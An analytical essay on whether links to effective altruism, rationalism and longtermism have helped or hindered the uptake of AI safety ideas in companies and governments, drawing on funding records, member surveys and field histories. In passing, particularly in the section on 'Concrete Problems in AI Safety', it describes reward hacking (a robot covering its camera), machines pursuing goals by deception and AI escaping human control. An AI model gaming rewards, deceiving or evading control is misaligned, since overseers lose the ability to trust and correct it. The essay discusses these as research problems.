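# How ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism affect the uptake of AI safety ideas in companies and governments

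## The movements, the safety ideas and what counts as uptake

Members of three overlapping movements, effective altruism, the rationalist community and longtermism, did much of the early work on the dangers of advanced AI. People disagree about whether that history now helps or hinders the work in AI companies and governments. In September 2026, during a dispute over how fast AI development should go, the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

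AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, which in this dispute mostly means harm from advanced systems that escape human control or that people misuse. A safety idea is a claim about such a danger, or a practice meant to reduce it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these claims concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

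### What the movements hold

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Much of EA's appeal comes from how little it can cost to save a life. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) cites an estimate that preventing one death from malaria with bednets costs about $3,500, while the US government typically values a life at around $9.5 million. MacAskill and Pummer define EA as a project rather than a moral theory, and say a person can pursue it without joining the EA community or even having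 heard of it.

The rationalist community grew up around blogs and forums on sound reasoning. Its members study probability and common errors of judgement so that they can form true beliefs and reach their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded their main forum, LessWrong, in 2009. In 2000, he had already started the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies existential risk from AI.

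Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill proposed the name in October 2017. In the post *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) distinguished this view from "strong longtermism", which holds that improving the long-term future is *the* key priority. He wanted "longtermism" to refer to the weaker view, partly because he expected policymakers and business leaders to find that view attractive and to push back against the stronger one.

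Effective altruists came to AI by a different route than rationalists did. EA's early causes were poverty and disease, and the case for also working to prevent extinction rests on a calculation. MacAskill and Pummer put the number of people who could live on Earth over the next billion years at around 10^16. If all those lives count, then lowering the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion (10^-13) is worth as much as saving 10^16 × 10^-13 = 1,000 people today for certain. MacAskill and Pummer raise this as an objection to EA, since it seems to let tiny probabilities outweigh everything else. They reply that EA presupposes no view on how to weigh possible future people, and that effective altruists reasonably disagree about it.

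However, people can care about AI safety without accepting that argument, and a minister can adopt a safety idea while rejecting longtermism entirely. MacAskill himself points out that someone who thinks extinction is likely this century but can be prevented has reason to work on that for the sake of people already alive. With eight billion people on Earth, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations.

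The movements overlap. The *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census* listed EA and AI alignment (the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend) among the "branches and descendants" of LessWrong. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described longtermism as a growing strain of EA, popular with a small elite in technology and politics.

That description appeared in October 2022, when EA's reputation was about as good as it has ever been. MacAskill had published a book on longtermism in August, with an endorsement from Elon Musk, as The Conversation's *Longtermism* recounts. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of EA and its best-known public face, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement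 had grown steadily until then and suffered badly afterwards. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, now says it is "on an up", but his evidence, attendance at a conference in New York, is weak. A hostile essay, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), claims that the scandals led many effective altruists to stop using the name. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. It also makes the movement's reach harder to measure, because people who drop the label can keep the same beliefs, friends and jobs.

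### Who effective altruists are, and how alignment researchers differ

The best picture of EA's members comes from its own survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In the 2024 round, 2,078 people answered the questions on background. About 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Some 70 per cent placed themselves on the left, 12 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right, while 7 per cent were libertarian. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 76.6 per cent were on the left and 2.9 per cent on the right. The movement may have drifted slightly towards the centre, but the number of respondents also fell by about 42 per cent between the two rounds, and a change in who responded could produce the same shift. Nobody knows the true make-up of the community, so the survey's organisers cannot check their sample against it. Still, the gap between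 left and right is far too large to be explained by sampling alone. Forlini calls EA "a textbook political target" for a Republican administration.

The same survey shows that the movement has several priorities. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70 per cent of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Asked to divide EA's resources, respondents gave 35 per cent to longtermist causes, 37 per cent to causes that help people in the near term and 24 per cent to animals. Support for work on AI has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and is higher among the most engaged members, who gave 39 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to near-term human causes. Engaged members are also the most likely to work for EA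 organisations, so an official or executive who meets effective altruists through their work on AI meets an unrepresentative part of the movement. Robinson told the news agency AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety", and that global health has received much more money than AI for many years.

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research, approached the overlap from the other side. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. The two groups shared a low regard for tradition and had almost no conservatives (four among the researchers, two among the effective altruists). Both leaned left, and both scored above the general population in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. They differed on these points:

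| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Politically progressive | about 55% | about 80% |
| Ratio of men to women | almost 9 to 1 | about 2 to 1 |
| Typical age | mostly under 30 | mostly over 30 |
| Moral values | lean towards liberty | lean towards compassion |

AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Researchers with no connection to either site would mostly have missed the invitation, so the figures probably understate the difference between the two groups.

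A second, disputed result was that the effective altruists in the sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but predicted that other effective altruists would put AI risk first. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's main focus. David Moss, one of the researchers behind the EA Survey, objected that "promising" is a poor measure because a respondent can call every cause promising. He added that in his larger samples, the most engaged members put AI near the top when asked about resources. Moss's evidence is the better guide to what members would fund. But both sides accepted that a sizeable minority of effective altruists think the movement has shifted too far towards AI, and Moss's objection doesn't undermine AE Studio's finding that effective altruists overestimate how much their fellow members care about AI.

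*EA Safety* (Rao 2026) treats EA, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as a single "EA formation". Rao argues that its borders are too porous for debates about membership to be useful, and that what matters is who has absorbed a shared way of thinking and acts on it. This is a fair point about tracing influence, because people can adopt ideas without joining a movement. But his approach can't show whether ties to EA affect the uptake of safety ideas. If AI safety is part of the formation by definition, every company that adopts a safety practice automatically has a tie to EA, so the effect of those ties on uptake can't be tested.

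### Four kinds of association

An association is a link between a safety idea and a movement. It can come about in four ways, and they often come apart.

An idea is associated with a movement by origin when people in the movement developed it first, as with the early research at Yudkowsky's institute on how to design a "friendly" AI. It is associated by funding when the movement's donors pay for the work. For example, Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An idea is associated by staff when people with ties to the movement do the work. Anthropic's early employees and funders had deep ties to EA, although neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist, according to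 Scribner.

The last kind is a label that others apply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with links to EA; "doomer" is a hostile term for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Such a label can be based on real links through money and people, or on very little. Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, sees a reference to longtermism in the name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance. That may be right, but "long-term" also appears in names unrelated to longtermism, such as those of many pension funds.

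The distinction matters because the four kinds should work differently. Money and staff can change what an organisation is able to do, whatever the public thinks of the donors. A label changes only what people think, and they can apply it to someone who has never met an effective altruist.

### Four degrees of uptake

"Uptake" can mean anything from a line in a speech to a cancelled product. Take the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Its uptake can reach four rising degrees:

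1. People talk of it. An executive praises testing in an interview. For safety ideas in general, the clearest case is the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of researchers and executives, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
2. An organisation writes it into policy. A developer publishes a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
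3. The organisation gives it money and staff. The developer hires testers and gives them computing power and time with the model. Companies already pay for safety research of other kinds: AE Studio's respondents included alignment researchers at OpenAI and Meta.
4. The organisation lets it stop or delay something. A test turns up a dangerous ability, and the developer postpones the release.

The steps are ordered by how much an organisation or country risks by taking them. Talk risks almost nothing, while a delay can lose a company customers and, many officials believe, lose a country ground to its rivals. An organisation can skip a step, for instance by paying for tests that no published policy requires. Progress can also stall, as in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave loud public warnings about AI and Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Anyone who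 claims that association with EA has helped or hurt safety ideas therefore has to specify the degree of uptake. For example, a hostile label could make officials stop using the word "existential" in speeches while every testing team stays in place.

### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose the AI companies that employ the most effective altruists also test their models most thoroughly. These employees may have persuaded the companies to test. But founders who already worried about AI may have both set up the tests and hired people who shared their worry. Commentators may also have called a company "EA" because it tests its models, in which case the uptake came before the association.

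An invented example shows how the figures can mislead. Ten of twenty companies have founders who worry about AI, and only those founders introduce model testing. Eight of them also hire effective altruists, as do two of the other founders. Eight of the ten companies that employ effective altruists therefore test their models (80 per cent), compared with two of the ten that do not (20 per cent), even though the effective altruists caused none of the difference.

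A correlation can also hide real effects. EA-funded experts might bring an idea into a ministry while the EA name makes the minister wary of it. If the two effects are equally strong, ties and uptake will be uncorrelated. Counting only declared effective altruists adds another error, because it misses people who dropped the name after FTX. Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the name attached to an idea, and from comparing single organisations before and after their people or politics changed.

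There are four competing explanations for that record. The first is that the movements carried safety ideas into places that would otherwise have ignored them. A geneticist at the New York conference told AFP, in the report on eNCA, that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. The second is that association with the movements now holds the ideas back, because people who distrust the movements reject the ideas too. The third is that the dispute is really about what the movements believe and how much power they have, and the label is secondary. This complaint comes both from the left, as in Futrelle's *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (2026), and from the Trump administration. The fourth is that commercial and political interests explain the resistance, and EA is a convenient target for officials worried about the effects of slowing AI down. Forlini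 reports that they fear losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market.

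## The view that the movements carried safety ideas into industry

When OpenAI opened in December 2015, no law required AI companies to study how their systems might escape human control, and universities had no established training in the subject. Rationalists had been writing about it for over a decade. By then they and the effective altruists also had donors, ways of training newcomers and friends in the laboratories. On this view, the two movements used these resources to bring safety ideas from web forums into companies, most of which would otherwise have ignored the ideas until at least 2023, when AI risk became front-page news.

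The links predate OpenAI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind was the first company to declare that it wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its founders therefore knew some of the people most worried about AGI before they had made much progress towards building it.

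### Early money

The best-documented payment is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI, then still a non-profit, in 2017. The published terms were $10 million a year for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership, and it expected less from the money itself. It thought the organisations leading AI research would largely determine whether people could do good safety work and whether other researchers would take that work seriously.

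The thinkers who had first warned about AI received much less. Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute $3.75 million over three years, despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). It gave about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). EA's largest funder had evidently decided that working through the companies was the best way to advance safety ideas.

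The grant is weaker evidence than it looks that money changed OpenAI, because the company had already begun to take up safety ideas. OpenAI contacted Open Philanthropy first to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy already considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team at some point, were working there before the grant.

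Effective altruists still argue about the grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so made the danger worse. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, an argument Campos and Schiff trace to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. If Moskovitz is right, the money made little difference, and the grant's effect on safety depends on what Karnofsky did with his board seat. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes a later interview in which Karnofsky described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised to check whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". This is the right test, but outsiders can hardly apply it, because board members do most of their work in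 private.

Total spending on AI safety is easier to trace. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, put Open Philanthropy's spending in the field since 2017 at about $336 million, 12 per cent of all its giving, with about $46 million of that in 2023. The post also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams. That estimate is the size of the teams multiplied by average pay, then doubled to cover overheads, and it probably leaves out a lot of expensive computing. By these figures, one foundation's spending was on the same scale as that of the four companies combined.

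The sums have since grown greatly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. (The January 2025 post put its 2024 giving at $63.6 million, probably because it counted a narrower range of grants.) Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected 2026 figures for thirteen funders that add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient accounts for more than half of this. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second with $250 million.

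But most of this money arrived too late to explain why companies first took up safety ideas. That explanation has to rest on the much smaller grants of the 2010s and what people did with them.

### Recruits, vocabulary and friendships

In 2017, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to *Building the Field of AI Safety*, a career guide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical research.

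The movements built much of the route that brought people with AI safety ideas into companies. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) opens with an imagined case that it describes as realistic. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity. Discussions there about how to do the most good persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a technology company building language models, and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time.

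Several organisations help people along this path. 80,000 Hours, a career adviser that grew out of EA, runs a job board. BlueDot Impact offers introductory courses. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Campos and Schiff explain that the funders had to pay for such services because the field had no degrees or recognised credentials, and somebody therefore had to decide which untested people to back.

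Building the field outside universities was fast but had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Independent checking may be one of those strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of the ten alignment papers in its pilot sample cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. The sample was tiny, and one person did all the coding. Still, a company can hire a researcher even if nobody has replicated their results, whereas a sceptical professor has good reason not to accept those results yet.

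The forums also gave recruits and employers a common vocabulary. Writings from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes popularized "alignment" and "corrigibility" (the property of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off), and safety researchers still use both words. These names matter because a manager can't easily advertise a job, set a budget or ask for a progress report on a problem that has no name.

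People then brought their safety vocabulary into the laboratories through friendships. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers had attended the dinner at which OpenAI's founders planned the organisation. Amodei later left to start Anthropic, and Christiano to start a non-profit research centre. Such close ties help explain how quickly the laboratories considered safety ideas. They don't show who persuaded whom, since people who already agree about something important often become friends.

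### The network as an epistemic community

Ahmed and colleagues describe this network as an epistemic community, a political science term for a network of experts who share beliefs, methods and policy aims. They studied four "core sites" of the AI safety community: its web forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. They concluded that the ideas of EA, longtermism and existential risk are foundational to the field, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student can discover the field through a forum, learn its assumptions there and later publish her own research on the same forum. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues expect this to keep the ideas in circulation.

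The network also reached people outside it. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that FTX's Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. She said they treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask what project was behind it. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to EA. If that was common, some people in companies and universities took up the ideas without ever seeing them labelled as EA.

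Ahmed is a critic of the community, and her paper appeared in a journal issue about power and ideology in AI. So the movements' critics and supporters agree that the movements had great influence. Their agreement is some evidence of that influence, but both sides have a reason to exaggerate it, because it gives supporters credit and makes the critics' target more important. The study also describes how the community sustains itself and spreads, but more detail couldn't make up for the lack of a comparison between companies that the community reached and similar companies that it didn't.

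*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports that the 17 safety experts interviewed disagreed with the field's standard views more often than the interviewers had expected. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of the AI safety community's own writing, found that discussion shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks and did not split into camps. These findings suggest a community with a common language and meeting places but no fixed doctrine, which may have made it easier for people in companies to join.

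Theory also helps to explain why companies were the easier target. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which an epistemic community tends to persuade:

- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- their aims fit existing institutions and rest on respected data;
- they act early, or while the matter is still technical;
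- they are more credible and united than their rivals.

At OpenAI in 2016, the experts had excellent access and came early enough to help shape the organisation. Governments were harder to influence. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish found that the safety community had many features of an epistemic community but gained no lasting influence on policy, mainly because of rivalry between the two countries.

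### How "Concrete Problems" turned philosophy into engineering

Access would have achieved little if the ideas had stayed in their original form. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal doesn't include sparing them. An engineer in 2016 might have found the example frightening or silly, but it didn't suggest any practical work to do.

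*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, changed that. It set out five research problems, with a cleaning robot as its main example. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace three of them back to older philosophical worries:

| Problem | In a cleaning robot | Older worry |
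|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Bostrom's paperclip maker |
| Reward hacking | It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera | Yudkowsky's scenarios of machines that pursue their goals by deception |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner has no time to check everything it throws away | How people could supervise a superintelligence |
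| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket | |
| Distributional shift | It learned its job in a factory and now works in an office | |

Machine-learning researchers had studied the problems in the last two rows, safe exploration and distributional shift, for years, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The paper listed them with reward hacking and oversight, which made those newer problems look like ordinary parts of the discipline.

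Engineers could adopt this agenda without the philosophy because the problems already occur in small systems. A researcher can build a simple game, watch a program cheat at it, measure how often it cheats, try a remedy and publish the result. None of this requires a view on when superintelligence will arrive or how much future generations matter. In Cross's terms, the paper met the third condition, a fit with existing institutions and their standards of evidence.

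Companies also had a commercial reason to care, since a product that follows the wording of its instructions but not their intent is a bad product. One safety technique that proved commercially useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Christiano, developed it to convey goals that are hard to write down. It later became a standard part of making chatbots useful.

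Companies readily adopted the part of the safety agenda that improved their products, but an engineer can spend a career working on reward hacking without ever asking the company to delay a release. Roytburg and Miller cite a criticism known as "safetywashing", which is presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. The translation in *Concrete Problems* clearly helped safety ideas win money and staff, but it gave companies much less reason to let those ideas stop any of their work.

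It also carried the topics far beyond the movements. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors who had published there on safety but not ethics. That is many times the 600 or so people who do technical safety research full-time. The comparison is rough, because the safety keywords probably also matched many ordinary papers on reliability, but it is hard to believe that most of these authors came through EA or LessWrong.

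### Would the ideas have arrived anyway?

The main objection to this view is that worry about AI is much older than the movements, and that many people outside them have shared it or worked on safety. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, asked "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his standard AI textbook, written with Peter Norvig in 1995, five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, built their careers outside the movements. In 2023 Hinton resigned from Google, citing the risks of AI, and Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in development. Universities also did much related work. The January 2025 funding post cites a rough estimate that academia contributes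 about as much to AI safety as EA does, even after heavily discounting research that is only loosely relevant.

Effective altruists measure the effect of an action against what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a grant to a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are working on the same question, the grant may have little effect, because one of them would probably have found her results. The objection is that the movements may likewise have had little effect, because Russell, Hinton, Bengio and the universities would probably have carried safety ideas into industry without them.

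The movements may have led companies to take up safety ideas sooner, or companies may never have taken them up without the movements. Suppose that companies set up safety teams around 2016 and would otherwise have done so in 2023. The movements then brought the ideas in seven years earlier. Four kinds of evidence could help to distinguish between these two claims.

An outsider counts as an independent source only if he didn't learn the ideas from the movements. Russell's 1995 question was his own, but Navaie traces his later work on alignment, written with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark in 2015, to Bostrom. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy helped to fund the centre that Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. Evidence of what Hinton and Bengio had read and whom they had talked to before 2023 would help show whether they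 reached their views independently.

**How closely the ideas match.** Many people could conclude independently that a very capable machine might be dangerous, but far fewer would arrive at corrigibility or at the same way of testing for it. Safe exploration had its own history in machine learning and would surely have reached companies in some form without the movements. Nobody has pointed to a comparably developed other source for the ideas that came out of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's circles.

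If companies with no links to the movements adopted the same practices before anyone pressed them to, the movements were not necessary. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the field consider OpenAI and Anthropic much more concerned about risk than Meta, and credit the two companies' strong tradition of safety work. Late adoption by an unconnected company doesn't show that it would have done so without the movements, because companies copy each other. A company that starts testing its models in 2024 may be following a rival whose testers came from effective altruism.

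FTX's Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, then closed when FTX went bankrupt in November. The field nearly tripled in the next three years. This is weak evidence that it didn't depend on FTX's money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and the surge of interest that followed would have hidden almost any damage.

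Supporters of the view have a good reply to the objection, based on dates. Hinton's and Bengio's best-known warnings came after ChatGPT, about seven years after *Concrete Problems*. In 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* still described AI safety as a "nascent" field with no independent conference of its own. Universities might have taken up the subject eventually, but they were moving slowly. The claim that the movements brought safety ideas into industry earlier is therefore well supported, but the ideas did not clearly depend on the movements, at least in the case of the general worry about advanced AI, which too many people reached by other routes.

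The seven years are only a rough guide, because without the movements more than the safety teams would have been different. ChatGPT, which alarmed many people in 2023, relied on the feedback method that Christiano and Amodei helped to develop. Without that method, the alarm might have come later. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and is now a fierce critic, told Hendrix that without a family of techno-utopian ideologies, including rationalism and EA, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI". That claim is too strong, given how much money companies expect to make from AI and how old the ambition to build AGI is. But even a weaker version would mean that the movements helped to create the companies they then tried to make safer.

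A head start could still matter a great deal, because training people takes longer than approving a budget. When ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream concern, about 400 people were already working on it, and they had a shared vocabulary and a list of problems to test for. A company that wanted a safety team in 2023 could hire some of them.

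## The view that the association now holds safety ideas back

Many of the candidates for companies' safety teams in 2023 had come through the movements, and they brought other beliefs with them, some of which outsiders find strange. People who think the association now does harm often accept that the movements carried safety ideas into industry, but they argue that the movements' help has since become less important and the association more harmful. The movements helped a great deal when few others worked on AI risk, and most officials had never heard of EA then. Since 2023, many others have advocated for AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio, and EA has become better known through a fraud trial and the Trump administration's hostility.

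The argument has four premises:

1. People judge a claim partly by who makes it.
2. They judge an idea tied to a movement together with the movement's other commitments, such as the welfare of insects or the moral weight of people in the far future.
3. Opponents can therefore attack the movement and leave the idea unanswered.
4. People who dislike the movement stay out of the field, which keeps it narrow.

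### When the messenger weakens the message

A source cue is information about who holds a view, which people use as a shortcut to judge it. This is often reasonable. In a comment on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a 2025 EA Forum post, one reader gave the example of a declared Yankees fan who predicts that the Yankees will win the World Series. People give that forecast less weight than the same one from someone who merely follows baseball.

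An example with invented numbers shows the effect and limits of this discount. A minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger from AI is real. An independent expert would warn of it with 80 per cent probability if it were real and 20 per cent if it weren't. The expert's warning should raise the minister's estimate to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31 per cent. If the same warning came from someone the minister takes for a committed believer, who would give it with 95 per cent probability if the danger were real and 90 per cent if it weren't, the estimate should rise only to about 10.5 per cent.

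The minister has learned almost nothing, but he hasn't turned against the idea. The association holds an idea back only if people dislike the source enough to lean against the idea, or if they mistake independent experts for members of the movement and discount them too. That mistake is easy to make. Open Philanthropy helped to fund Russell's centre at Berkeley, so a suspicious reader can take even him for a member.

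Source cues also matter less when people can check a claim for themselves. An engineer who has watched a program cheat at a game needn't care who first worried about reward hacking, but a minister cannot test the claim that AI may escape human control within ten years that way. The association should therefore do most damage to claims about extinction and least to practices that already work on small systems. Experiments on labels are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice, and Open Philanthropy has funded some. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 in April 2024 to test how the public responds to different ways of branding EA and longtermism.

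### Insects, future people and bednets

An outsider can easily come across the movement's commitments together in one document. In its published strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) explains why it concentrates on advanced AI. It also says that it cares about the welfare of beings "regardless of location or substrate", meaning to include animals and possible digital minds, and that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most important things anyone can do.

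The association harms a safety idea only if listeners dislike the movement's other commitments and think they have some bearing on AI. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) compares research on how much insects feel to the obscure subjects that universities study, such as the Germanic Iron Age. People don't distrust a university's engineers because of its archaeologists, but university departments don't share a method, whereas effective altruists choose both insects and AI by asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. Someone who thinks this method misled them about insects therefore has a weak reason to distrust their answer about AI. That reason doesn't apply when a safety practice can be defended without the method, such as testing whether a company's model could help someone build a weapon.

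The movement also has commitments that most people like. Olvera cites an estimate that GiveWell, which recommends charities, has helped save about 340,000 lives, and points to work to remove lead from paint and spices. If voters thought of these first, the tie to EA might help. The premise depends on which commitments people have heard of, and Olvera complains that EA is now known for saying that AI will kill everyone.

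### Attacks on the movement, and people who stay away

When the Department of War set "Americanism" against effective altruism, it didn't have to dispute any finding about AI. Such an attack works if the audience judges the idea by what it thinks of the movement. It is also easy to make, because a reader can grasp in seconds that a researcher's funder also pays for work on farm animals, but needs hours to judge whether a company has tested its model properly.

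Attacking a safety idea by linking it to EA should work less well when the idea has other prominent backers. Anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction as an EA obsession has to explain why the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement about it. If opponents object to safety rules because of the cost, they would have found something else to say had EA not supplied a convenient insult. Where the attacks succeed, they should first affect what politicians say and write into policy, since politicians need public support.

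The claim that the association keeps people out of the field is harder to assess. AE Studio's survey found almost no conservatives among alignment researchers, but conservatives may be scarce among machine-learning researchers in general. For the claim to be true, there must be people who would otherwise have joined but who encountered the movement before the work and found no other way in. If it is true, it strengthens the rest of the argument, because when people who dislike EA stay away, effective altruists make up a larger share of the field and the EA label becomes more accurate.

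A narrow field also has fewer allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, describes a technical community that raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, which might have turned the public's fear and anger into political action. Olvera thinks the field is already opening up. AI safety now has its own training programmes, many newcomers join because they care about AI rather than EA, and in practice it "is becoming a separate movement". If so, the association probably kept more people out in the 2010s than it does today, although the field was then too small for anyone to measure the loss.

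### The members' own quarrel over names

Some effective altruists wanted to change how they recruited people before FTX collapsed. In July 2022, the programme officer who led Open Philanthropy's work on building the longtermist community wrote a memo, published on the EA Forum in 2023, proposing that recruiters talk more about existential risk and less about EA and longtermism. The officer worried that some able people find EA and longtermism too philosophical, and thought people could want to prevent a catastrophe that may be close without accepting either. In the officer's view, recruiters could simply say that the listener's own family might die because a few people are being reckless with a technology.

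The officer thought the plainer pitch was also more honest, because it seemed a little misleading to invite people to learn about doing good while expecting them to end up in AI. The plainer pitch might also be fairer to other effective altruists, because some who worked on global health or animal welfare felt that the AI work was damaging their own reputations.

In the memo, the officer gave the best evidence against the proposal, which was that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA. The officer knew of few who had come through concern about existential risk alone, though that may only reflect where recruiters had spent their effort. The officer still proposed a modest change, moving a medium-sized part of recruitment to the new pitch for a few years while keeping the old route open.

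Defenders of the old route through effective altruism reply that nobody yet knows which work on AI will do the most good, so the field needs people who keep asking and a community that rewards them for resisting money and power. Without these, an organisation might tone down its aims to win influence, hire people who never shared them, and forget what it wanted the influence for. A broader field does carry this risk, but the risk is to effective altruists' larger purposes. A ministry could still adopt model testing from people who had never thought about those purposes.

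McLean interviewed 17 experts about the field's mistakes and found no consensus. Nine criticised an overreliance on abstract theory, eight thought the field too insular and six thought it communicated badly. The EA name was not among the main complaints. Two experts disliked jargon that can make the field seem like a cult, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Four thought certain voices were too extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too timid about saying that AI might take over.

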